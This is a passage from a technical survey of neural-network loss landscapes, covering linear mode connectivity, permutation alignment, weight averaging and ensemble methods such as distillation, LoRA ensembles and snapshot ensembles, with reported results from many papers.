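$$B(\theta_a, \theta_b) = \max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \Bigl\{ \mathcal{L}\bigl((1-\lambda)\theta_a + \lambda\theta_b\bigr) - \bigl[(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}(\theta_a) + \lambda\mathcal{L}(\theta_b)\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

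Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is close to zero. For Garipov and colleagues' ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the training loss was 0.08 at the ends and 5.53 at the worst point of the straight line, so the barrier B was about 5.45. On the Bézier curve, the loss never exceeded 0.10.

A barrier that high suggests two very different networks. But a barrier can be high between two networks that compute exactly the same function, as a network with one input and two hidden units shows:

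$$f(x) = v_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

Swapping the two units gives an equivalent network with different weights.

| Network | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | f(3) | f(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Units swapped | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the correct outputs are 3 and 6, both networks have zero loss. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input, so its mean squared error is (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5. This is the highest loss on the line between them, so the barrier is 22.5 even though the two networks compute the same function.

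A curved path doesn't help in this tiny network. To get from 1 to −1, $w_1$ has to pass through zero, where only the second unit responds to the input. One unit can respond to positive or negative inputs but not both, so the loss must reach at least 4.5 somewhere on the path.

With a third, unused unit, the two units can swap without changing the network's output. Draxler and colleagues make this argument for a different small network, and it works here too. We first set the spare unit's incoming weight equal to the second unit's, then gradually transfer the second unit's outgoing weight to it. The second unit now has no effect on the output, so its incoming weight can change freely until it matches the first unit's. Repeating these steps completes the swap. Draxler and colleagues suggest that such spare capacity helps to explain why large networks have such flat paths.

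### The permutation conjecture

A hidden layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, or about $10^{1166}$, and each order gives an equivalent copy of the network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{55109}$ equivalent orderings for a ResNet50. Two runs could therefore learn similar hidden units and have a high barrier between them only because the units are stored in different orders.

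Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this is the main reason for the barriers between solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. Under the conjecture, if the networks are wide enough, reordering the units of one SGD solution should almost always remove the barrier between it and another. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had failed to refute it.

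In matrix form, let P be a matrix that reorders the units in layer ℓ. The reordered network has

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

where W contains a layer's weights and b its biases. The last matrix undoes the reordering before the next layer uses the units.

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods for finding a good order. The fastest, weight matching, chooses the order that puts network B's weights as close as possible to network A's. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the dot product of the two vectors. In the two-unit example, undoing the swap raises the dot product from 2 to 7, so weight matching would undo it.

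For deeper networks, the best order in one layer depends on the order in its neighbours, and finding the best combination is computationally intractable. The algorithm therefore works on one layer at a time:

1. Pick a hidden layer of B and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Score every possible pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights.
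3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which is a standard problem with fast exact solutions.
4. Repeat with the other layers until nothing changes.

Weight matching takes seconds to a few minutes and uses no data. Ainsworth and colleagues used it to achieve the first zero loss barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only with networks much wider than usual. ResNet20 networks of ordinary width still had a barrier after matching. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

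It isn't clear how far these results support the idea of a single basin. A failed search for a reordering can't refute the conjecture, because another reordering might have worked. Success with pairs doesn't prove it either. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence allows a different reordering for every pair, whereas a single basin would require one reordering of each network that connects it with all the others. The paper also found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, which is the first sign that this stronger claim may hold.

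Theory gives partial support too. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for certain networks without nonlinear units, reordering can connect solutions that previously had no continuous low-loss path between them. But Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering can connect linearly. SGD doesn't seem to find such solutions, so linear connectivity probably depends on training as well as architecture.

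### Alignment leaves the disagreement unchanged

Alignment only reorders network B's units, so it doesn't change B's predictions or any measure of how much they disagree with network A's. Garipov and colleagues report that two independently trained ResNet-164 networks chose different classes for 19.97% of the CIFAR-100 test images. An alignment that removed the loss barrier entirely would not change that figure or the ensemble's accuracy, NLL or calibration.

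The number of basins is a poor guide to the number of different predictors. In the two-unit example, a barrier separates two solutions that compute the same function, while two aligned ResNets can lie in one basin and still compute different functions. The barrier doesn't matter for an ensemble, because the ensemble averages the two networks' predictions and never uses the weights on the path between them.

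The barrier matters a great deal for a different technique, averaging the weights to get a single network. Entezari and colleagues had this use in mind, and in their conference slides they require the solutions to be functionally diverse and to lie in one basin. The conjecture therefore doesn't imply that all seeds learn the same function.

Ainsworth and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembling, using two ResNet20 networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. One part contained 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other had the opposite mix. After alignment, the network with averaged weights had a lower test loss and was better calibrated than either original. An ensemble of the two originals did better still, but required twice as much computation per prediction.

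The height of a barrier also depends partly on how averaging weights affects the hidden units, not only on the functions at its ends. *REPAIR* (2022) found that averaging makes hidden units' outputs vary less across inputs with each successive layer, until the deepest units respond almost identically to every input. The average network in the two-unit example is an extreme case, since it gives the same output for every input. The barrier that Kwok and colleagues found after alignment is therefore weaker evidence of different functions than a direct measurement of disagreement would be.

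### Width can connect networks without alignment

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently wide networks barely need their neurons reordered. Researchers had generally assumed that wide networks are easier to connect because they offer more possible orders to choose from. The team averaged the weights of independently trained networks without reordering them, fitted a temperature for the result on 20% of the test set, and measured the loss on the rest. The table gives the barrier at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network of fully connected layers, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images.

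| Network and dataset | Width | Accuracy lost, unaligned | Loss barrier, unaligned | Loss barrier, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | ×16 | 0.5 points | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | ×16 | 2.5 points | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | ×16 | 1.3 points | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ×32 | 2.7 points | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Alignment gave a higher barrier in three of the four cases, but the results varied so much between pairs that this may be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging also did little harm.

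The explanation is surprising: these networks connect because their weights are so different. Let $W_a$ and $W_b$ be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the inputs that the layer normally receives. In the averaged network, the layer receives roughly $(z_a + z_b)/2$ and its output before the ReLU is

$$\frac{W_a + W_b}{2}\cdot\frac{z_a + z_b}{2} = \frac{W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a}{4}$$

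In wide networks, Ito and colleagues found that the cross terms $W_a z_b$ and $W_b z_a$ are close to zero, so each network's weights almost ignore the other's signals. The ReLUs also behave almost linearly, partly because few units are strongly active in both networks. The two functions then pass through the averaged network side by side. If this holds at every layer, the output after ℓ layers is

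$$f_\ell\bigl(x;\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_a + \theta_b)\bigr) \approx \frac{f_\ell(x;\theta_a) + f_\ell(x;\theta_b)}{2^\ell}$$

For the last layer, this is a scaled-down sum of the two networks' logits. With three layers and no normalisation, it equals a quarter of their average. The predicted class is the same as for an ensemble that averages logits, but the confidence is far too low, so the barrier disappears only after temperature scaling.

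The midpoint of the line therefore approximates a two-network ensemble inside a single very wide network. This is further evidence that two linearly connected networks need not make the same predictions. But the effect depended on strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When Ito and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.003 to 0.0001, the cross terms returned and the barriers were large again. They also tested only image classifiers on fairly simple datasets.

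### Connected means, disconnected Bayesian predictions

A newer result shows that connectivity also depends on which kind of prediction is measured. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, studied networks in which every weight has its own normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. Such a network can predict with every weight set to its mean (the mean network), or it can draw many sets of weights from the distributions and average their predicted probabilities (the Bayesian model average).

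Ryum and Kang trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 1, 8, 16 and 32 times the normal width, with six networks from different seeds at each width, grouped into three pairs. They interpolated the means and standard deviations of each pair without aligning the units, and tested both kinds of prediction at 25 points on the path, using 128 samples for each Bayesian average. They fitted a separate temperature on held-out images for each point and each kind of prediction, which ruled out simple differences in confidence.

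As width increased, the barrier for the mean network fell, as Ito and colleagues' work would suggest, but the barrier for the Bayesian average stayed large. At 32 times the normal width, the two were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but at the midpoint the Bayesian average was much less accurate than the mean network.

The cause is the same weakening of the signal that made temperature scaling necessary for Ito and colleagues. Suppose the two networks' signals are perpendicular and equally strong, and the cross terms are zero. The midpoint layer receives a multiple of $z_a + z_b$. When that multiple is one, the input's squared length is twice that of either signal. The output, $(W_a z_a + W_b z_b)/2$, has half the squared length of either network's normal output. The layer's gain, the ratio of squared output length to squared input length, is therefore a quarter of its normal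 value. The random variation in the weights hasn't shrunk, so its squared size relative to the signal is four times as large. Ryum and Kang measured median increases by factors of 3.9 at 16 times the normal width and 3.8 at 32 times.

This suggests a remedy. If τ is the position on the path from 0 to 1, multiply every standard deviation by

$$c(\tau) = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

The factor is 1 at both ends, which leaves the original networks unchanged, and 0.5 at the midpoint, which cuts the squared noise to a quarter. The rescaling removed most of the temperature-calibrated barrier and lowered it for every pair at the two largest widths. Without temperature calibration, the barrier fell from 1.66 to 0.90 nats at 16 times the normal width, and from 1.59 to 0.72 nats at 32 times. Some of the barrier remained in both cases, so the noise in individual layers doesn't explain all of it.

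In these experiments, much of the Bayesian barrier came from excess noise at the midpoint, so the barrier is weak evidence of how much the two original networks disagree. The size of the noise also depended little on the images. In two control runs at 16 times the normal width, the typical standard deviation was within 0.1% of what the networks would have learned from the prior alone (the distribution assumed for the weights before training). Ryum and Kang leave open whether the barrier would be as large if the standard deviations varied more from weight to weight.

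## Can members from a single basin match members from several?

A single basin can contain an ensemble almost as accurate as a deep ensemble, at least for small convolutional networks. But so far, researchers have found such ensembles only by training the members to copy networks from other basins. Without this training, members from one basin share too many mistakes, and their ensemble falls further behind a deep ensemble on harder tasks.

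This question matters most for large models, because few teams can afford to pretrain one several times. They usually fine-tune every member from the same pretrained network, and the members often end up in one basin.

### How early a run settles into a basin

Two runs that share only the first part of training usually end in the same basin, even if they see the remaining data in different orders. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how long the shared part has to be:

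1. Train one network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train each to the end, with different data orders and different random changes to the images, such as flips and crops.
3. Measure the barrier between the two final solutions at 30 points along the straight line, using error instead of loss.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" counts two copies of a network as connected if the error rises by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their weights. When the copies split at the start of training, only a small network trained on MNIST met this threshold. For every larger network, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The larger networks all met the threshold when the copies split a little later.

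| Network and dataset | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These figures use test error. On training error, ResNet-50 needed a longer shared start, and Inception-v3 never passed within the range tested.

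Copies that split later also have less training time left to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for a full-length run after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule. This made no visible difference for the two CIFAR-10 networks, so the state of the network at the split matters more than the time remaining.

### Building an ensemble inside one basin

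Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, used the shared-start result to test whether an ensemble needs several basins. They compared ordinary deep ensembles with five-member ensembles whose members were meant to share a basin.

Checking the members two at a time isn't enough, because the average of all five can be poor even if some pairs connect well. Lion and colleagues therefore measured joint connectivity:

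$$q_{\text{joint}}(\lambda) = \text{Acc}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i\theta_i\Bigr) - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i\,\text{Acc}(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight vector of member i, and the $\lambda_i$ are random positive numbers that add up to one. The first term is the accuracy of a single network with the mixed weights, and the second is the average of the members' own accuracies, weighted by the same $\lambda_i$. Lion and colleagues averaged the difference over 50 random mixtures. A large negative value means the members lie in different basins. A value near zero means they share one, and a positive value means the mixed network is more accurate than the typical member.

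They tried four constructions:

- **Checkpoints at a constant learning rate.** Train one network, lower the learning rate to 0.01 and hold it there. Keep training, and save a copy each time another full run's worth of epochs has passed. A cyclical learning rate would instead try to push the network out of its basin.
- **Branched runs.** Train one network for the first part of a run, then continue from that point five times with different data orders. The shared part was 10 of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100, and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).
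- **Permuted deep ensembles.** Train an ordinary deep ensemble, then reorder the members' hidden units with weight matching to bring them into one basin.
- **Distilled members.** Train an ordinary deep ensemble, then train new members inside one basin to imitate its predictions.

The table gives the test accuracy of each ResNet20 ensemble and, in brackets, its joint connectivity in percentage points. All figures are averages over three repetitions.

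| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.43% (−71.74) | 78.15% (−68.16) | 62.85% (−53.78) |
| Constant learning rate | 94.00% (1.48) | 74.95% (3.30) | 58.36% (2.80) |
| Branched | 94.17% (−0.14) | 75.92% (0.86) | 59.83% (0.75) |
| Permuted, matched to one member | 94.43% (−25.84) | 78.15% (−44.89) | 62.85% (−46.30) |
| Permuted, matched to all members | 94.43% (−14.64) | 78.15% (−41.02) | 62.85% (−44.54) |
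| Distilled | 94.46% (−0.64) | 77.56% (0.39) | 62.61% (−1.35) |

On CIFAR-10, every construction comes within half a point of the deep ensemble. This is a weak test, because the deep ensemble is only 1.4 points better than its average member. On the harder datasets, the checkpoints and branched runs clearly share a basin but fall 2 to 4.5 points behind the deep ensemble.

The permuted ensembles keep the deep ensemble's accuracy exactly, since reordering units doesn't change any predictions. Connecting all five members by reordering would therefore have proved that one basin can hold a deep ensemble with no loss in performance. But matching every member to the first left the others unconnected to each other, and matching each member to all the rest helped only a little. Lion and colleagues' conclusion that permutations can't bring an ordinary deep ensemble into a single basin is too strong,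 because a failed search doesn't rule out a better ordering, and connectivity after matching improves with width.

### The cost of a shared start

Branched members are as accurate as independent ones, but their ensemble does worse because averaging them helps less. On CIFAR-100, a deep ensemble gains 4.71 points over its average member, while the branched ensemble gains 2.39. The shared start therefore reduces the gain by 49%. The reduction is 28% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on Tiny ImageNet.

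These losses are close to the 29%, 43% and 45% that the late-branching curve of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues would predict for the same shared fractions of training. The match may be partly luck, because they fitted the curve to disagreement between language models, whereas the observed losses are based on accuracy gains in image classifiers. Still, it suggests that diversity declines gradually as the shared part of training gets longer, with no sudden drop when the runs start to share a basin. Lion and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-100, where later branching made the members better connected but less diverse.

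In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found a larger gap with a cruder method. They trained two copies of a network on separate halves of CIFAR-10, then took ensemble members from the straight line between the two sets of weights. With a 22-layer ResNet, this ensemble reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ensemble of networks from different seeds. Two members made the same mistake on 19.7% of images, compared with 10.5% for different seeds. The accuracy gap was only 1.4 points for a network with one hidden layer. But networks on the line are weighted averages of the two trained networks, so the ensemble had little chance of being diverse, and the branched runs are a fairer test of how well members from a single basin can perform.

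### Copying predictions from other basins

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. Lion and colleagues started each student from an early checkpoint of the deep ensemble's first member, at the same point where they had branched the runs. Each student had a different member of the deep ensemble as its teacher and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\bigl(\sigma(f_{\theta_j}(x_i)/\tau)\,\|\,\sigma(f_\theta(x_i)/\tau)\bigr) - \beta\log\sigma(f_\theta(x_i))_{y_i}\Bigr]$$

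where $f_\theta$ gives the student's logits, $f_{\theta_j}$ gives the teacher's, and σ is the softmax. The first term penalises differences from the teacher's predictions, and the second is the ordinary loss on the true labels. Setting β to 1 removes the teacher and gives a branched run. Lion and colleagues used β = 0.2, so the teacher had most of the weight.

The temperature τ makes both sets of predictions less extreme, which lets the student also learn from the smaller probabilities. The paper uses τ = 3, which changes a two-class prediction of 0.99 to 0.82.

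The distilled ResNet20 ensembles stayed in one basin and came within 0.6 points of the deep ensemble on all three datasets. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did less well:

| Vision transformer ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 85.10% | 59.88% | 44.05% |
| Branched | 84.28% | 57.81% | 39.50% |
| Distilled | 84.55% | 58.70% | 42.31% |

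Distillation closed about 62% of the gap between branched and deep ensembles on Tiny ImageNet, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on CIFAR-10. These transformers started from random weights and were much less accurate than the ResNets, so the results may not carry over to the large pretrained transformers in common use.

Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled around one solution become more diverse only by losing accuracy. Lion and colleagues point out that those samples came from a fully trained network, whereas their own branched off early in training. A basin can therefore contain more variety than sampling near its final solution reveals.

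### Better members or more varied ones?

Distillation often improves a network even when the teacher is no better than the student, because training on the teacher's softened predictions acts as regularisation, which reduces overfitting. The distilled ensembles might therefore have improved without learning anything specific to other basins. As a control, Lion and colleagues trained ordinary deep ensembles with the same distillation loss. This raised accuracy by only 0.27 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 1.64 and 2.78 for the single-basin ensembles. They conclude that regularisation probably isn't the explanation.

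The accuracy of the individual members makes this less clear. In the table, "gain" is the ensemble's accuracy minus that of its average member.

| ResNet20 ensemble | CIFAR-100: average member | CIFAR-100: gain | Tiny ImageNet: average member | Tiny ImageNet: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branched | 73.53% | 2.39 | 55.80% | 4.03 |
| Distilled, one basin | 75.33% | 2.23 | 58.69% | 3.92 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.44% | 4.71 | 55.36% | 7.49 |
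| Distilled deep ensemble | 75.20% | 3.22 | 58.65% | 4.64 |

Distillation improved the members by about the same amount whether or not they shared a basin. In the deep ensemble, averaging then helped less, which cancelled most of that improvement. In the single basin, the gain from averaging didn't grow but stayed about the same, so almost all of the improvement reached the ensemble. The distilled ensemble caught up with the deep ensemble mainly because its members were better.

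The control rules out the simplest version of the regularisation argument, in which distillation improves every ensemble equally, but it doesn't show that the students needed teachers from different basins. A sharper test would give every student in the basin the same teacher. If that ensemble were just as accurate, the variety among the teachers would have contributed nothing. Lion and colleagues don't report this test.

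Comparing the two distilled ensembles is probably the fairest way to measure the disadvantage of a single basin, since their members are almost equally accurate. In this comparison, the deep ensemble is ahead by 0.86 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet, and the two are level on CIFAR-10.

The result still shows that accurate ensembles exist within one basin, so separate basins aren't strictly necessary for high accuracy. But Lion and colleagues had to train a full deep ensemble before they could find a single-basin one, and they present the method only as a way to study the loss landscape.

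There is less evidence on uncertainty. Lion and colleagues say they want to learn how a single basin affects calibration, but they don't report calibration error. They plot the ensemble's loss (NLL) on CIFAR-100, and late branching worsens it less if the members are distilled. On eight kinds of image corruption from CIFAR-100-C, distilled ensembles were about as accurate as deep ensembles. Lion and colleagues didn't test OOD detection. The smaller gain from averaging could signal a problem there, because many detectors rely on members disagreeing.

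### Fine-tuning from one pretrained network

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually share far more training than they do separately. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights with pairs trained from random weights. They used chest X-rays and other images, including photographs, clip art and quick sketches.

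The fine-tuned pairs had no performance barrier between them, while pairs trained from random weights did, even when both networks started from the same random weights. Fine-tuned networks also made more of the same mistakes and used more similar internal features. On clip art, their weights were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays (200 against 255), but there too, only the networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them.

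Language tasks may be less uniform. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning a pretrained language model can lead to any of a few basins, and that models in the same basin tend to generalise to unfamiliar text in similar ways. A search found no reordering of the units that merged these basins.

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse an ensemble performs when its members all start from the same pretrained network. They used ten ResNet-50 networks pretrained separately on ImageNet, five with labels and five without, using a self-supervised method. They compared five-member ensembles fine-tuned from a single pretrained network with ensembles in which each member was fine-tuned from a different one.

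StarSSE is a method for deliberately exploring a single basin. It fine-tunes one network in the usual way, then trains all the other members in parallel from that network, often with a higher learning rate or for longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

| Pretraining and target dataset | One pretrained network, new seeds | One pretrained network, StarSSE | Five pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
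| With labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 98.06% | 98.14% |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

Separate pretraining was best in every row, by up to 2.4 points over new seeds alone. StarSSE beat new seeds in five of the six rows. This is some of the clearest evidence that deliberate exploration can beat random seeds, but the comparison is unusually unfavorable to seeds because all the runs start from the same trained weights.

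Leaving the basin didn't help either. With a higher learning rate and longer training, the members moved further from the pretrained weights, overfitted the new dataset and lost the benefit of pretraining. StarSSE worked best with settings that kept its members inside the basin.

The advantage also disappeared on the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, where the best StarSSE ensembles did worse than ensembles of ordinary fine-tuned networks. Averaging the weights of the StarSSE members into one network worked better on these images than averaging their predictions.

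### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

LoRA makes an ensemble of large models much cheaper, because all the members share one frozen network and only their small add-on matrices differ. For an input x to one layer, member i computes

$$h_i = W_0 x + B_i A_i x$$

where $W_0$ holds the frozen pretrained weights. $A_i$ reduces the input to a few numbers (the rank of the adapter), and $B_i$ expands them again. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, trained 16 such members for a pretrained vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, their ensemble had about a fourteenth of the parameters of 16 full networks and made predictions more than five times as fast.

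They report that it was also more accurate and better calibrated than an explicit ensemble, their term for one in which every member trains all its weights. HAM10000 is a set of about 10,000 close-up images of skin lesions.

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | NLL | HAM10000 accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all weights trained | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 |
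| One network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 83.2% | 0.085 | 0.569 |
| Explicit ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 |

The explicit ensemble also starts from a single pretrained network, so these results don't show that one basin beats several. Much of the advantage comes from LoRA itself. On CIFAR-100, a single LoRA network has a better ECE and NLL than the explicit ensemble of 16. Averaging 16 LoRA networks raises the ECE from 0.014 to 0.035, because the individual networks are not overconfident and averaging makes the ensemble underconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this. The HAM10000 scores may be too favourable to every method, because the data split didn't keep images of the same lesion or patient together.

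A small number of adapters may be enough. *EulerLoRA* (2026) compares the 16-member ensemble with one that has two higher-rank adapters. On CIFAR-10, the 16-member ensemble had an accuracy of 95.9%, an ECE of 0.003 and an NLL of 0.128, while the two-adapter ensemble had 95.4%, 0.007 and 0.138.

Mühlematter and colleagues, who adapted a network to new classification tasks, argue that LoRA members are more diverse than fully fine-tuned ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found the opposite when they continued the original training of language models. Even with a rank equal to half the model's width, their LoRA pairs disagreed less than half as much as fully trained pairs from the same checkpoint.

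### Calibration and unfamiliar data in language models

The calibration benefit of a single LoRA network is less reliable for language models than these image results suggest. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large. LoRA had a lower ECE on QNLI and MNLI but a higher one on SST-2 and RTE.

Adapters that look similar on familiar data can also behave very differently elsewhere. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested LoRA adapters, trained from different seeds, for a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The adapters' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 87.2% on the collection used for training and from 52% to 92% on a different collection.

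The adapters therefore generalised differently even though they shared a pretrained network. Averaging them improved ECE on the familiar data, but on the new collection the average was no better calibrated than a single adapter and less accurate than the best one. Temperature scaling cut a single adapter's ECE on the new collection to 3.6%, but it needed labelled examples from that collection.

For OOD detection, *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tested an ensemble that needs even less compute, in which 32 output layers share one frozen language model. The members learned to sort newsgroup posts into five categories, and the detector had to flag posts with their words shuffled. With disagreement between members as the measure of uncertainty, the ordinary version scored 0.825. Training the output layers to have perpendicular weights raised this to 0.881 without reducing accuracy. Members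 that share a single frozen network can therefore still disagree in useful ways, but the experiment doesn't show how much more several separately pretrained networks would add.

### Variety around large pretrained models

In large language models, useful variety may lie very close to the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of a model and counted how often its score on a task improved by at least some margin m:

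$$\delta(m) = P\bigl[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\bigr]$$

Here s is the score, θ the pretrained weights and ε random noise. Among models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of changes that improved the score rose with model size. The altered models were also specialists. A change that helped with mathematics might hurt performance on chemistry, for example, and this specialisation increased with model size.

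Gan and Isola turned this into an ensemble method that needs no gradient descent. It generates many random variants, scores them on a small labelled set, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same training computation. The comparison with PPO and GRPO favours the ensemble, because those two methods gave only one answer per question. Some of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

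This seems to contradict what Fort and colleagues found with random changes to small image classifiers. The difference may come from pretraining on varied data. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue simple curves. Random changes to its weights produced a wide range of continuations when it had been trained on several types of curve, but very little variety when it had been trained only on straight lines.

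Gan and Isola measured the accuracy of the final answers, not the quality of any probabilities. Their method also selects variants for a particular task, so its success doesn't mean random variants would give a good measure of uncertainty. In machine translation, *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) found that ensembles with more varied outputs tended to produce better translations. Sampling more widely around a single mode increased that variety and sometimes improved the translations.

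## Can one training run collect modes as well as separate runs?

For a fixed amount of training, one run can often produce a better ensemble than several short independent runs, at least on small image datasets. But each member usually improves the ensemble much less than an independently trained network would, so the ensemble needs more members, and each one adds a forward pass to every prediction. The better choice therefore depends on whether training or prediction takes more compute.

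### Snapshot Ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, made a single network settle into several solutions in turn. They divided one ordinary training run into M cycles:

1. Start the cycle with a high learning rate, $\alpha_0$.
2. Lower the rate almost to zero, so that the network settles into a low-loss solution.
3. Save a copy of the weights.
4. Jump back to $\alpha_0$, which knocks the network out of that solution, and begin the next cycle.

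The learning rate at step t of a run with T steps follows a cosine curve:

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\text{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right)$$

With cycles of 100 steps and $\alpha_0 = 0.2$, the learning rate is 0.2 at step 1, 0.1 at step 51, almost zero at step 100 and 0.2 again at step 101. The ensemble averages the predictions of the last few copies. Training takes as much compute as training one network, but prediction takes one forward pass per copy.

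Huang and colleagues also ran a version that draws new random weights at the start of every cycle. This is a deep ensemble whose members each get only 1/M of the usual training, so snapshots and independent seeds can be compared at equal training and inference compute. On the CIFAR datasets, the ResNets trained for five cycles of 40 epochs and the DenseNets for six cycles of 50. On Tiny ImageNet, every network trained for six cycles of 25 epochs. The table gives test error, with $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ for the snapshots.

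| Network and dataset | One fully trained network | Short independent runs | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5.52% | 6.66% | 5.32% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 28.02% | 24.54% | 24.19% |
| ResNet-110, Tiny ImageNet | 46.50% | 42.60% | 39.40% |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.43% | 5.95% | 4.73% |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 23.55% | 21.38% | 21.56% |
| Wide ResNet-32, Tiny ImageNet | 39.63% | 35.53% | 32.90% |
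| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 4.52% | 3.44% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 19.25% | 18.38% | 17.41% |

Snapshots beat the short independent runs in 13 of the 14 combinations of network and dataset that Huang and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the short runs did worse than a single fully trained network with every architecture, because 40 or 50 epochs from scratch weren't enough, whereas each snapshot after the first builds on the training in earlier cycles.

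This is evidence that deliberately collecting modes can beat using independent seeds, but only when the training budget is small. The baseline splits a single network's training budget across five or six runs, and two or three longer runs might have done better. The lead on CIFAR-100 is also fragile, since the short independent runs won with two of the four architectures when $\alpha_0 = 0.1$. The comparison also uses error rates, which don't directly measure calibration.

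The learning-rate restarts matter. When Huang and colleagues saved the same number of copies from a run with an ordinary learning-rate schedule, DenseNet-100's error on CIFAR-100 was 19.30%, no better than a single network's. Ashukha and colleagues cite studies of snapshots' path through weight space as a sign that snapshots reach different modes.

### Fast Geometric Ensembling

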